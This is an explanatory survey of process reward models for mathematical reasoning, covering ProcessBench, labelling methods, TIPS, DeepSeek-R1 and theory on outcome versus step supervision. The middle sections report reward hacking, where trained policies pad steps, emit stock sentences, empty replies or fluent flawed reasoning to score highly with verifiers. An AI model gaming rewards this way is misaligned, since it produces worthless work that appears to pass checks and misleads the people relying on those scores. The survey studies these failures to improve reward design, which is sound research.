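A verifier can help to pick or produce right answers even if it can't find where a solution goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests the ability to find errors. It has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the verifier must identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none.

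Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth labeled it, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed, so the test may underrepresent errors that are hard to identify.

The F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that approves every solution has a = 0 and b = 100, so its F1 is 0. The headline figure is the average F1 over the four problem sets.

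Among solutions with a right answer, the share that contained a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. So on the hardest problems, a continuation that ends in the right answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were correct.

### What went wrong with Monte Carlo labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, from the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models, describe applying the Math-Shepherd recipe to about 500,000 problems. The resulting PRMs were no better than majority voting at choosing among eight solutions. After this failure, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources.

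| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8, average of seven benchmarks | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A large language model's judgment of each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2 on the best-of-8 test, higher than all four. On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels scored well above the others, even though it had the least data and its labels cover only MATH problems. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 4.0% of the errors on Omni-MATH and accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 7.7.

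Zhang and colleagues traced the poor error-finding to the label, which measures whether a step leads to a right answer rather than whether the step is valid. Best-of-N scoring hides the problem because it rewards a PRM for accepting right answers with faulty reasoning and penalizes it for rejecting them. On ProcessBench solutions of this type, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the faulty step in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

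The researchers also found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, the one with the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Because the lowest score largely decides how a solution is ranked, those PRMs were working much like outcome reward models.

The label's meaning also affects how to combine the step scores. Multiplying them, as Lightman and colleagues did, makes little sense for success rates, because a solution whose scores go from 0.75 to 0.75 to 1 gets a product of 0.56 despite ending with a success rate of 1. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, using only the last score worked better.

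To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the data, and training on it worked as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set. A larger version of this method produced PRMs that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, and both beat majority voting in best-of-8. Hard labels worked best with the most lenient cut-off, which counted a step as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeded. This suggests that completers often fail from valid steps.

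### Implicit step rewards and PRIME

Monte Carlo labelling takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model, by the estimate of Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They found a way to read step scores out of an outcome reward model directly. It starts with two copies of a language model. One, the reference, stays fixed. Training adjusts the other so that it gives right solutions a higher probability than the reference does, and wrong solutions a lower one. The reward for step t is then

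r_t = β × log[π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

where y_t is the step, y_<t is everything before it, π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained copy and the reference, and β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. If the trained copy gives a step a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. With 0.1 against 0.4 it is about −0.069. The same formula works for single tokens.

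Yuan and colleagues proved that the sum of these rewards up to a given step is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways the reference model might continue. This sum always lies between the values that the soft and hard labels estimate. But the averaging identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the outcome model's own final scores, not that those scores or the steps are correct.

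PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later revised), the policy generates a group of attempts, and PRIME derives the step rewards during training from outcome labels alone. The advantage combines the step rewards with the outcome reward, and the baseline for each attempt comes from the other attempts in its group. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks whose outcome is either right or wrong.

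Implicit PRMs have a mixed record as verifiers. In Yuan and colleagues' best-of-64 tests on MATH, their implicit PRMs beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, and extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, two models from PRIME's developers, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. Their best-of-8 scores were 61.6 and 62.0, well below majority voting. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports higher ProcessBench scores for the same models, 34.5 and 46.6. A log-ratio has no obvious cut-off between right and wrong, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even the higher scores are below the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels.

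### Labels from a model's own probabilities

All these methods need an answer key. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did without one. They insert a plus sign after every step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. Suppose that for a three-step solution the model gives a plus after step 1 a probability of 0.9 and a minus after step 2 a probability of 0.7. "First error at step 2" then scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If a plus after step 3 would have a probability of 0.8, "no error" scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.22. (The researchers add logarithms, which gives the same order.)

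Scoring each solution alone in this way gives only the model's own judgment. The new step is to put many solutions in one long text, each with its supposed error marked, so that the earlier ones serve as worked examples for the later ones. A PRM built on the same model then learns, by reinforcement learning, to propose error positions that make the whole collection score well. The joint score can be very high if every solution has its error marked at the same position, wherever the real errors are, so the team had to add a correction.

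Gadetsky and colleagues used the solutions in PRM800K without the labels. On ProcessBench, their trained PRM averaged about 48, against about 37 for the same model scoring solutions one at a time, with the largest gains on the two hardest sets. It still scored below the smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human labels, which reached 56.5. In best-of-8, Gadetsky and colleagues found no real difference between their PRM, at 60.1, and a counterpart trained on the human labels, at 60.0. But all ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. As a reward in training, the unsupervised PRM was less prone to exploitation than its counterpart.

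*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports less encouraging results for training without annotations. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the best model in the comparison was trained with additional large-scale step supervision.

### TIPS: a reward for the right verdict

Also in September 2026, Fan and colleagues returned to plain outcome labels to train a generative verifier. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), gives the verifier a problem and a finished solution. The verifier writes out its checking, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't, and nothing in the training checks the marks on the steps.

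The verifier generates several responses to the solution with 28 + 12 = 50, which ends with each friend paying 12.50 dollars. In some it redoes the sum, marks line 3 as invalid and rejects the answer, and in others it accepts the answer without checking the lines carefully. Only the rejections earn a reward. GRPO then raises the probability of everything in those responses, including the redone sum and the mark on line 3.

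Training on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each labelled only as right or wrong, raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2. The model has 4 billion parameters and reasons at length before it answers.

| Verifier | Labels used in training | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on Math-Shepherd's data | Monte Carlo | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | human | 56.5 |
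| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SCAN (a refined Monte Carlo method) | Monte Carlo | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted only | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI, 2024), prompted only | none | 87.9 |

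The jump from 28.9 and 56.5 to 85.2 partly reflects differences between the models, not just the labels. The first two verifiers are older models that output a score without writing anything, and the newer Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat both before any training. The rows for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are a fairer comparison. TIPS leads SCAN by 16 points there, although SCAN's verifier also outputs only scores.

Writing out the checking is essential to the gain from training. When Fan and colleagues had the same model output only the labels, its score started at 47.5 and rose 0.7 points in training, compared with 13.9 points with written checking. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary reinforcement learning on solving mathematics problems left the model's ProcessBench score at 62.8, slightly below where it began. Two doctoral-level annotators also read the Instruct version's output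 on 60 solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and its explanation was also right in 38 of those.

In best-of-8, by contrast, TIPS raised the Thinking model's average only from 72.8 to 73.3. Zhang and colleagues' warning about that test seems to apply here too.

### Why it should work, and when it should not

Fan and colleagues explain the transfer with information theory. Suppose the verifier can't predict from a first reading whether the answer is right, but its verdict is nearly always correct once it has written out its checking. The written text must then contain the missing information. If sound steps almost always lead to a right answer and faulty steps to a wrong one, information about the answer is also information about the steps. More exactly, the text's information about the steps is at least the initial uncertainty about whether the answer is right, minus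 an allowance for wrong verdicts, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which steps were valid.

If the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits, a 5% verdict error rate subtracts 0.29 bits and the remainder subtracts 0.1 bits, so the text must carry at least 0.51 bits about the steps. The guarantee can never exceed one bit because the verdict is only right or wrong, whereas picking out the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits. A text that revealed only that there was a mistake somewhere could satisfy the bound. The theory makes it plausible that the verifier learns something about the steps, but the evidence that it learns to locate errors is experimental.

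The argument also implies that the method should fail in some cases. The verifier doesn't need to check the steps if it can predict from the first reading whether the answer is correct. The guarantee no longer holds if training doesn't reduce the errors in the verifier's verdicts, or if valid steps are only weakly related to success. A weak model may also be unable to write useful checks.

Two of the experiments fit these predictions. In tasks for tool-using agents, a failure often comes from something the agent never did, so no single step is clearly wrong. TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error in these tasks from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. When the team trained the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it learned a shortcut for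 predicting that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning improved on both measures. For models at risk of learning this shortcut, the researchers suggest stopping training once verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, which requires no step labels.

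## What happens when a model is trained against a learned step verifier

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how far a policy can exploit a PRM's errors when trained only on the PRM's scores. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters. It attempted problems from the 2024 AIME, and GRPO reinforced the attempts that a PRM scored highest. The researchers separately recorded how many final answers were right.

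They tried two PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identifies the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score as the reward. This is the PRM by Zhang and colleagues that had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary groups these two quite different failures together as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

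### Elaborate errors and empty answers

The policy trained against the Skywork PRM learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. To find out how much of the reward came from wording, the researchers had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the reworded ones. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% could come from better reasoning or from anything else that survives rewording, such as the number of steps or the amount of algebra.

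The policy trained against the Qwen PRM came to give the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high.

The way the researchers combined the step scores helps explain both results. When the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step can lower the reward but can't raise it. A policy that gets nearly every problem wrong therefore does best by stopping before it does any mathematics. When the reward is the last step's score, an early error doesn't reduce it as long as the PRM scores the last step highly, so a long and impressive solution can earn a high reward. But the two PRMs also differed in size and training labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule.

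### What the verifiers notice

Tiwari and colleagues also altered existing solutions, or the questions those solutions answered, and measured how the scores changed. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork PRM for these tests.

| Change | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
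| Solution made terser | no | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sentence order changed within a step | no | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question deleted | yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen PRM gave almost the same scores when there was no question at all. That fits its failure in training, since a verifier that hardly uses the question can't tell that a harmless sentence leaves it unanswered. The Skywork PRM barely reacted to false assumptions. (For swapped questions, the paper's text describes a cluster of Skywork scores falling by about 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.20.)

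Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen PRM, which usually detected changed numbers. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average, while rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered the smaller Skywork PRM's score by 0.169. Part of that difference may come from the PRMs' sizes, but the policy had probably also learned to use phrases that the PRM overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain.

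Rewording a solution has little effect on its score, but adding steps can raise it. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant restatements and checks into solutions without changing the answers. This raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked well against the smallest PRM and poorly against the two larger ones.

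### A small policy on problems it could not solve

The training experiment is stronger evidence about these particular PRMs than about training with PRMs in general. The policy was small and the problems were much too hard for it, so there were hardly any right solutions to reinforce. If each attempt has a 3% chance of being right, a group of eight contains a right one only 22% of the time. Rewarding right answers might not have taught the policy much either, but the researchers did not run that comparison. The experiment showed that these PRMs give high scores to worthless solutions and that ordinary training finds such solutions. It leaves open whether a PRM's reward is useful when the policy can often solve the problem, and whether the same failures would occur if the reward included an answer check.

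A small policy can improve when a PRM supplies its only reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, already specialised in mathematics, on about 8,000 MATH problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.5 to 40.3, almost the same as the 40.6 it reached when rewarded for correct final answers. These figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they leave out any later decline.

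The later decline can be severe even with a larger policy and solvable problems. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy after removing problems that a reference model never solved. The reward came from a language model that judged the reasoning but, unlike a step verifier, gave each whole solution a single grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 32.8% to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. The solutions then grew longer without getting better. After training step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum of 1.0.

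That judge had a reference solution to compare with, and it agreed with human graders on 91.2% of a fixed sample of solutions. Stopping training at step 300 would have kept the gain in accuracy. But the reward kept rising after that point, so the developer could have known when to stop only by checking the answers.

### The arithmetic of combining step scores

Suppose that a PRM gives these step scores to four attempts at a problem:

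- a sound solution with five steps at 0.9 each;
- the same solution padded to ten steps, again at 0.9 each;
- one stock sentence, at 0.99;
- a five-step solution with a mistake in the third step, which scores 0.2, while the others score 0.9.

| Combining rule | Sound | Padded | Stock sentence | One mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 3.8 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
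| Product | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Last score minus first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a sum, padding doubles the reward, and more padding can raise it without limit. Taking the minimum removes the gain from padding but scores the stock sentence above the sound solution, as do the average, the product and the last score. An average can also reward padding. Shihab and colleagues show that adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes its average by m/(k + m) times the difference between the new steps' average score and the old average. For example, adding five restatements that each score 0.95 to five steps that average 0.8 raises the average to 0.875.

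The last row comes from rewarding each step for the change in score since the previous one. When these changes are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the first. In the ticket solution with 28 + 12 = 50, the changes in the success rate add up to −0.375, the final rate of 0.125 minus the initial 0.5. Padding can't raise this total unless it raises the final score. If the scores are estimated success rates, the total measures how much the chance of success changed during the attempt. If they are judgments of validity, the total is not very informative, because a solution that is valid throughout gets zero.

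None of these rules ranks the sound solution above both the padded one and the stock sentence. The PRM in this example gives high scores to text that adds nothing, and no way of combining those scores can fully correct for that.

### Limiting what padding can earn

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO. They rewarded it for the right answer and added the sum of the step scores from a process reward model (PRM). A right answer was worth 5 points and each step at most 1. The policy learned to write steps such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and eventually steps of one word or an emoji. One such solution collected 146.42 points, which takes more than 140 steps. The reward for the right answer didn't prevent this, because padding could earn many times as much.

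They tried two remedies. The first, clipping, replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above the threshold get 0 and weaker ones get a penalty. With η at 0.8, a step at 0.9 gets 0 and a step at 0.2 gets −0.6. Padding therefore earns nothing. An empty solution also gets 0, the highest possible value, so the reward for the right answer has to provide the reason to solve the problem.

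The second remedy also uses differences, but in the opposite direction from the last row of the table. Each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets no PRM reward and the one before it keeps its full score. If the first four of five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0. For each of the first four steps, the rewards from that step onward add up to its own score. A step's credit from the PRM therefore depends only on how good the solution looked at that point, and neither later padding nor a later mistake can change it.

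| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Right answer only | 30.58% |
| Right answer + raw PRM scores | 11.16% |
| Right answer + clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Right answer + differences | 30.68% |
| Right answer + both remedies | 31.44% |

The figure for raw PRM scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell further after that. The remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear whether the repaired PRM then contributed much. For five of the six policies that Gao and colleagues trained, the two remedies together beat the answer-only reward by 0.2 to 0.9 points on MATH. For the sixth, they scored 0.4 points lower. The gains were somewhat larger when the policy sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token.

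### Giving credit by the worst step

Cheng and colleagues attributed most reward hacking with PRMs to summing the step scores, and replaced the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. Their PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps. For a three-step solution with scores of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.8, summing from each step onward gives credits of 1.1, 0.2 and 0.8, so the wrong step gets positive credit. The minimum rule gives −0.6, −0.6 and 0, which penalizes the wrong step but also penalizes the correct step before it.

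The method multiplies every score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and then sums the results as usual. The weights add up to 1, and nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to that score. The rest of the training code can stay the same because it still sums scores.

When the PRM's step scores were summed, a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average on five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. It had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach the problem, which the PRM scored highly, and to skip the solution. With the minimum rule, the policy reached a reported average of 49.3 using PRM scores alone, though the five printed scores average 48.3. Training on right answers alone gave 48.3. The policy trained with the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the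 same accuracy on MATH-500 as the one trained on right answers alone.

The minimum rule only delayed the hacking. At about training step 270, the policy began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, much like the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against the Qwen PRM. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the PRM scoring each step from only the text up to that point, which means it can't take into account that nothing follows. They suggested that a generative verifier might avoid the problem, but did not test one.

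### Bringing the answers back in

Adding answer checks for a random tenth of the problems stopped the collapse in the same experiment and raised the best average to 53.3. Most of the increase came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.3 to 46.0. This mixture also had the best average with the two other policies, 2 to 3 points above the PRM alone.

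Answer checks can also reward bad solutions. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores in one run, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. Both the answer check and the PRM rewarded these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

Tan and colleagues let the judge's score affect only solutions with right answers. Their method first computes the usual GRPO advantage from whether each answer is right. It then computes a second advantage from the judge's grades, comparing right solutions only with each other, and adds the two. Suppose that two of four attempts are right and the judge grades them 1 and 0.5. The answers give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The grades add +1 to the better of the right solutions and −1 to the other, for totals of +2, 0, −1 and −1. A long, wrong solution can't gain anything from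 a high grade. If all four answers are right, the grades still provide a training signal, while plain GRPO would have none.

With this method, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% when rewarded for answers alone and 46.7% when the researchers multiplied the grade by the answer check. Replacing the judge's grades with random ones gave worse results than rewarding answers alone, so the judge's grades contained useful information. A developer can also reduce the weight of step rewards to zero during training, as *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) did with a tool-using agent. Or they can check the verifier's own criticisms, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does for proofs.

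### How the labels affect the hack

Gadetsky and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' code and minimum rule to compare their unsupervised PRM with one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Both PRMs started from the same language model and used the same solutions. The researchers trained three policies against each PRM, with three runs per policy.

When trained against the PRM built from human labels, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at around the 30th update. From then on it wrote empty or nearly empty replies, which received a reward of about 0.65. Against the unsupervised PRM, the same policy lasted until about the 100th update, after which it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that 2n − 7 must equal 3 or −3 and stopped without solving for n, yet received a reward of 0.99.

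The two PRMs learned from different labels, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. To find out which difference mattered more, the researchers trained a third PRM by imitation on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. With this PRM, the policy no longer gave empty replies, but it still exploited the reward by writing its entire solution as one long step. The researchers concluded that which hack appears depends more on the pattern of labels than on the training procedure. This conclusion rests on one additional PRM tested on one policy, and the new hack also differed from the unsupervised PRM's. It was also milder, since the printed example reaches the right answer, but a step verifier can't show where a solution goes wrong if the whole solution is a single step.

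The other two policies, both specialised in mathematics, completed training on the unsupervised PRM's scores with no sign of hacking. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged about 4 points higher across three benchmarks than when it trained on right answers. These results are a counterexample, at least for a training run of 532 updates, to Cheng and colleagues' claim that hacking is inevitable when the reward comes only from a PRM.

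Their other recommendation also worked poorly. Gadetsky and colleagues added answer checks for a tenth of the problems, as Cheng and colleagues had done, but every policy trained with the human-label PRM still ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies. In one run with the smallest policy, the collapse came earlier than without the checks. The researchers suggest that checking a larger share of the problems, or weighting the answers more heavily, might have helped.

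## Training on final answers alone: DeepSeek-R1 and the comparisons at equal compute

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that gained most of its skill at mathematics and programming through training that used fixed rules to check its results. The reward in this training didn't depend on a trained verifier, so the model couldn't learn to exploit one.

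*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with the plainest form of the method. DeepSeek took a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text and trained it by reinforcement learning, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The main reward was for matching the correct answer in mathematics and passing test cases in programming. A second reward, with the same weight, was for putting the reasoning between two set markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect either reward.

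Each GRPO update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Responses also grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although it received no reward for individual steps.

Training of this kind needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, because a group in which every attempt fails provides no signal. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one right answer, but if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% do. DeepSeek reports in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that in early experiments models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on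 the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally trained counterpart.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, though that reward slightly lowered performance. It also used trained reward models, but only for requests such as general writing, where no rule can check the result. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Outcome rules therefore addressed reward hacking only for tasks with checkable answers.

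### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

DeepSeek had considered step rewards before. In 2024 Shao and colleagues gave GRPO its step version because they thought that a single reward at the end might be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex mathematics. For R1, DeepSeek tried PRMs early on and gave them up for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling is too slow and expensive to scale up.
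- Training against a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation. It gave no measurements to support this conclusion, and cautioned that its failure did not prove that PRMs can't work.

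Steps probably become harder to define and judge as models reason at greater length. A long response may contain a wrong line that the model corrects a few lines later, so a label that marks everything after the first error as wrong would also mark the correction as wrong. DeepSeek makes a similar point about PPO, whose second model has to predict the final reward from a partial response that the policy may later revise or contradict. Gadetsky and colleagues' later counterexamples show that reward hacking isn't inevitable, but DeepSeek trained a far larger model for far longer, which gives a policy more opportunity to find a verifier's errors.

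### How much a final result can reveal

These reasons are practical and leave open whether final results also contain too little information to learn from efficiently. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, final results contain enough.

Their main theorem concerns a fixed collection of attempts, each with H steps. Every step has a true reward, and the rewards in an attempt add up to a total between 0 and 1. Process supervision reveals the reward for each step, whereas outcome supervision reveals only the total. A developer who has only totals can proceed like this:

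1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. Using the first half, find the step-reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals.
3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Train a policy on the second half with any method that learns from step rewards.

Errors in the step scores can cancel. The function could score one step 0.3 too high and a later one 0.3 too low, and the total would still match. The proof shows that this can do only limited harm. Suppose many attempts pass through the same situation, and what happens next depends only on that situation. The later errors then don't depend on how each attempt got there, so they can cancel the earlier errors in all of these attempts only if the earlier errors were nearly equal, and equal errors don't favour one route over another.

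For any policy, the gap between its true expected reward and the one predicted from the filled-in step rewards is then at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often that happened in the data.

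The result depends on C, which compares the new policy with the data one step at a time. A cruder analysis compares how often whole attempts occur under each, and that ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the data contain two equally common actions at each of 10 steps, the situation doesn't depend on earlier actions, and the new policy always takes the first action. C is then 2, but the ratio for the whole attempt is 2^10, or 1,024. Since learning from step rewards also depends on C, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is H.

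Those factors can be large. To keep the bound constant, the amount of data, n, must grow with the cube of the number of steps, H, so attempts with ten times as many steps could need 1,000 times as much data. This is an upper limit, and a better proof might lower it, but the theorem does not guarantee that outcome labels will be enough at any particular budget.

The theorem is also less useful for language models than for robots, for example. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, but a language model's situation is all the text so far, so different texts never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single actions then essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for either.

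The theorem also holds only if the data cover the actions that good policies take, the true reward function is among those considered, and the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. Answer keys and human step labels don't meet this last condition. The ticket solution with cancelling errors, for example, gets full marks under the answer key although some of its lines are wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that answer checks can teach a policy to avoid such solutions. It also concerns the amount of data needed, not the amount of computation. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms, so a large gap is still possible.

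A second theorem in the same paper supports rewarding progress. If a step's reward is its advantage, meaning how much it changes a reference policy's chance of success, then the best policy under those rewards is also the best policy for the original task, whatever the reference policy. This can fail if the reward is the success rate itself.

Suppose there are two ways to begin a problem. After the first, the reference policy succeeds 90% of the time whatever it does next. After the second, it chooses at random between a move that always succeeds and one that always fails, so its success rate is 50%. The best plan is the second beginning followed by the right move. Adding up the success rates after each step gives this plan 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the first beginning 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so training on these sums would favour the worse plan. If the reference policy also picks its beginning at random,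 it starts with a success rate of 70%. Adding up the changes in success rate at each step gives +0.3 for the best plan and +0.2 for the other, which ranks them correctly.

### Step rewards on a fixed budget

Estimating those changes takes computation, and most comparisons don't account for it because they give each method the same number of training updates. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, published in November, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave each method the same compute budget. They measured the budget both in tokens generated during training, including any later discarded, and in hours of training on one type of chip. They did 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The experiments on step rewards used the four Qwen models.

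They also preregistered each study, writing down its hypotheses, main comparisons and margins before the main runs. The plans were internal files, not public registry entries, so the evidence for their timing is the file dates. Of the 34 plans that led to main training runs, 27 were last changed before the first of those runs, and six others changed afterward only in their comments.

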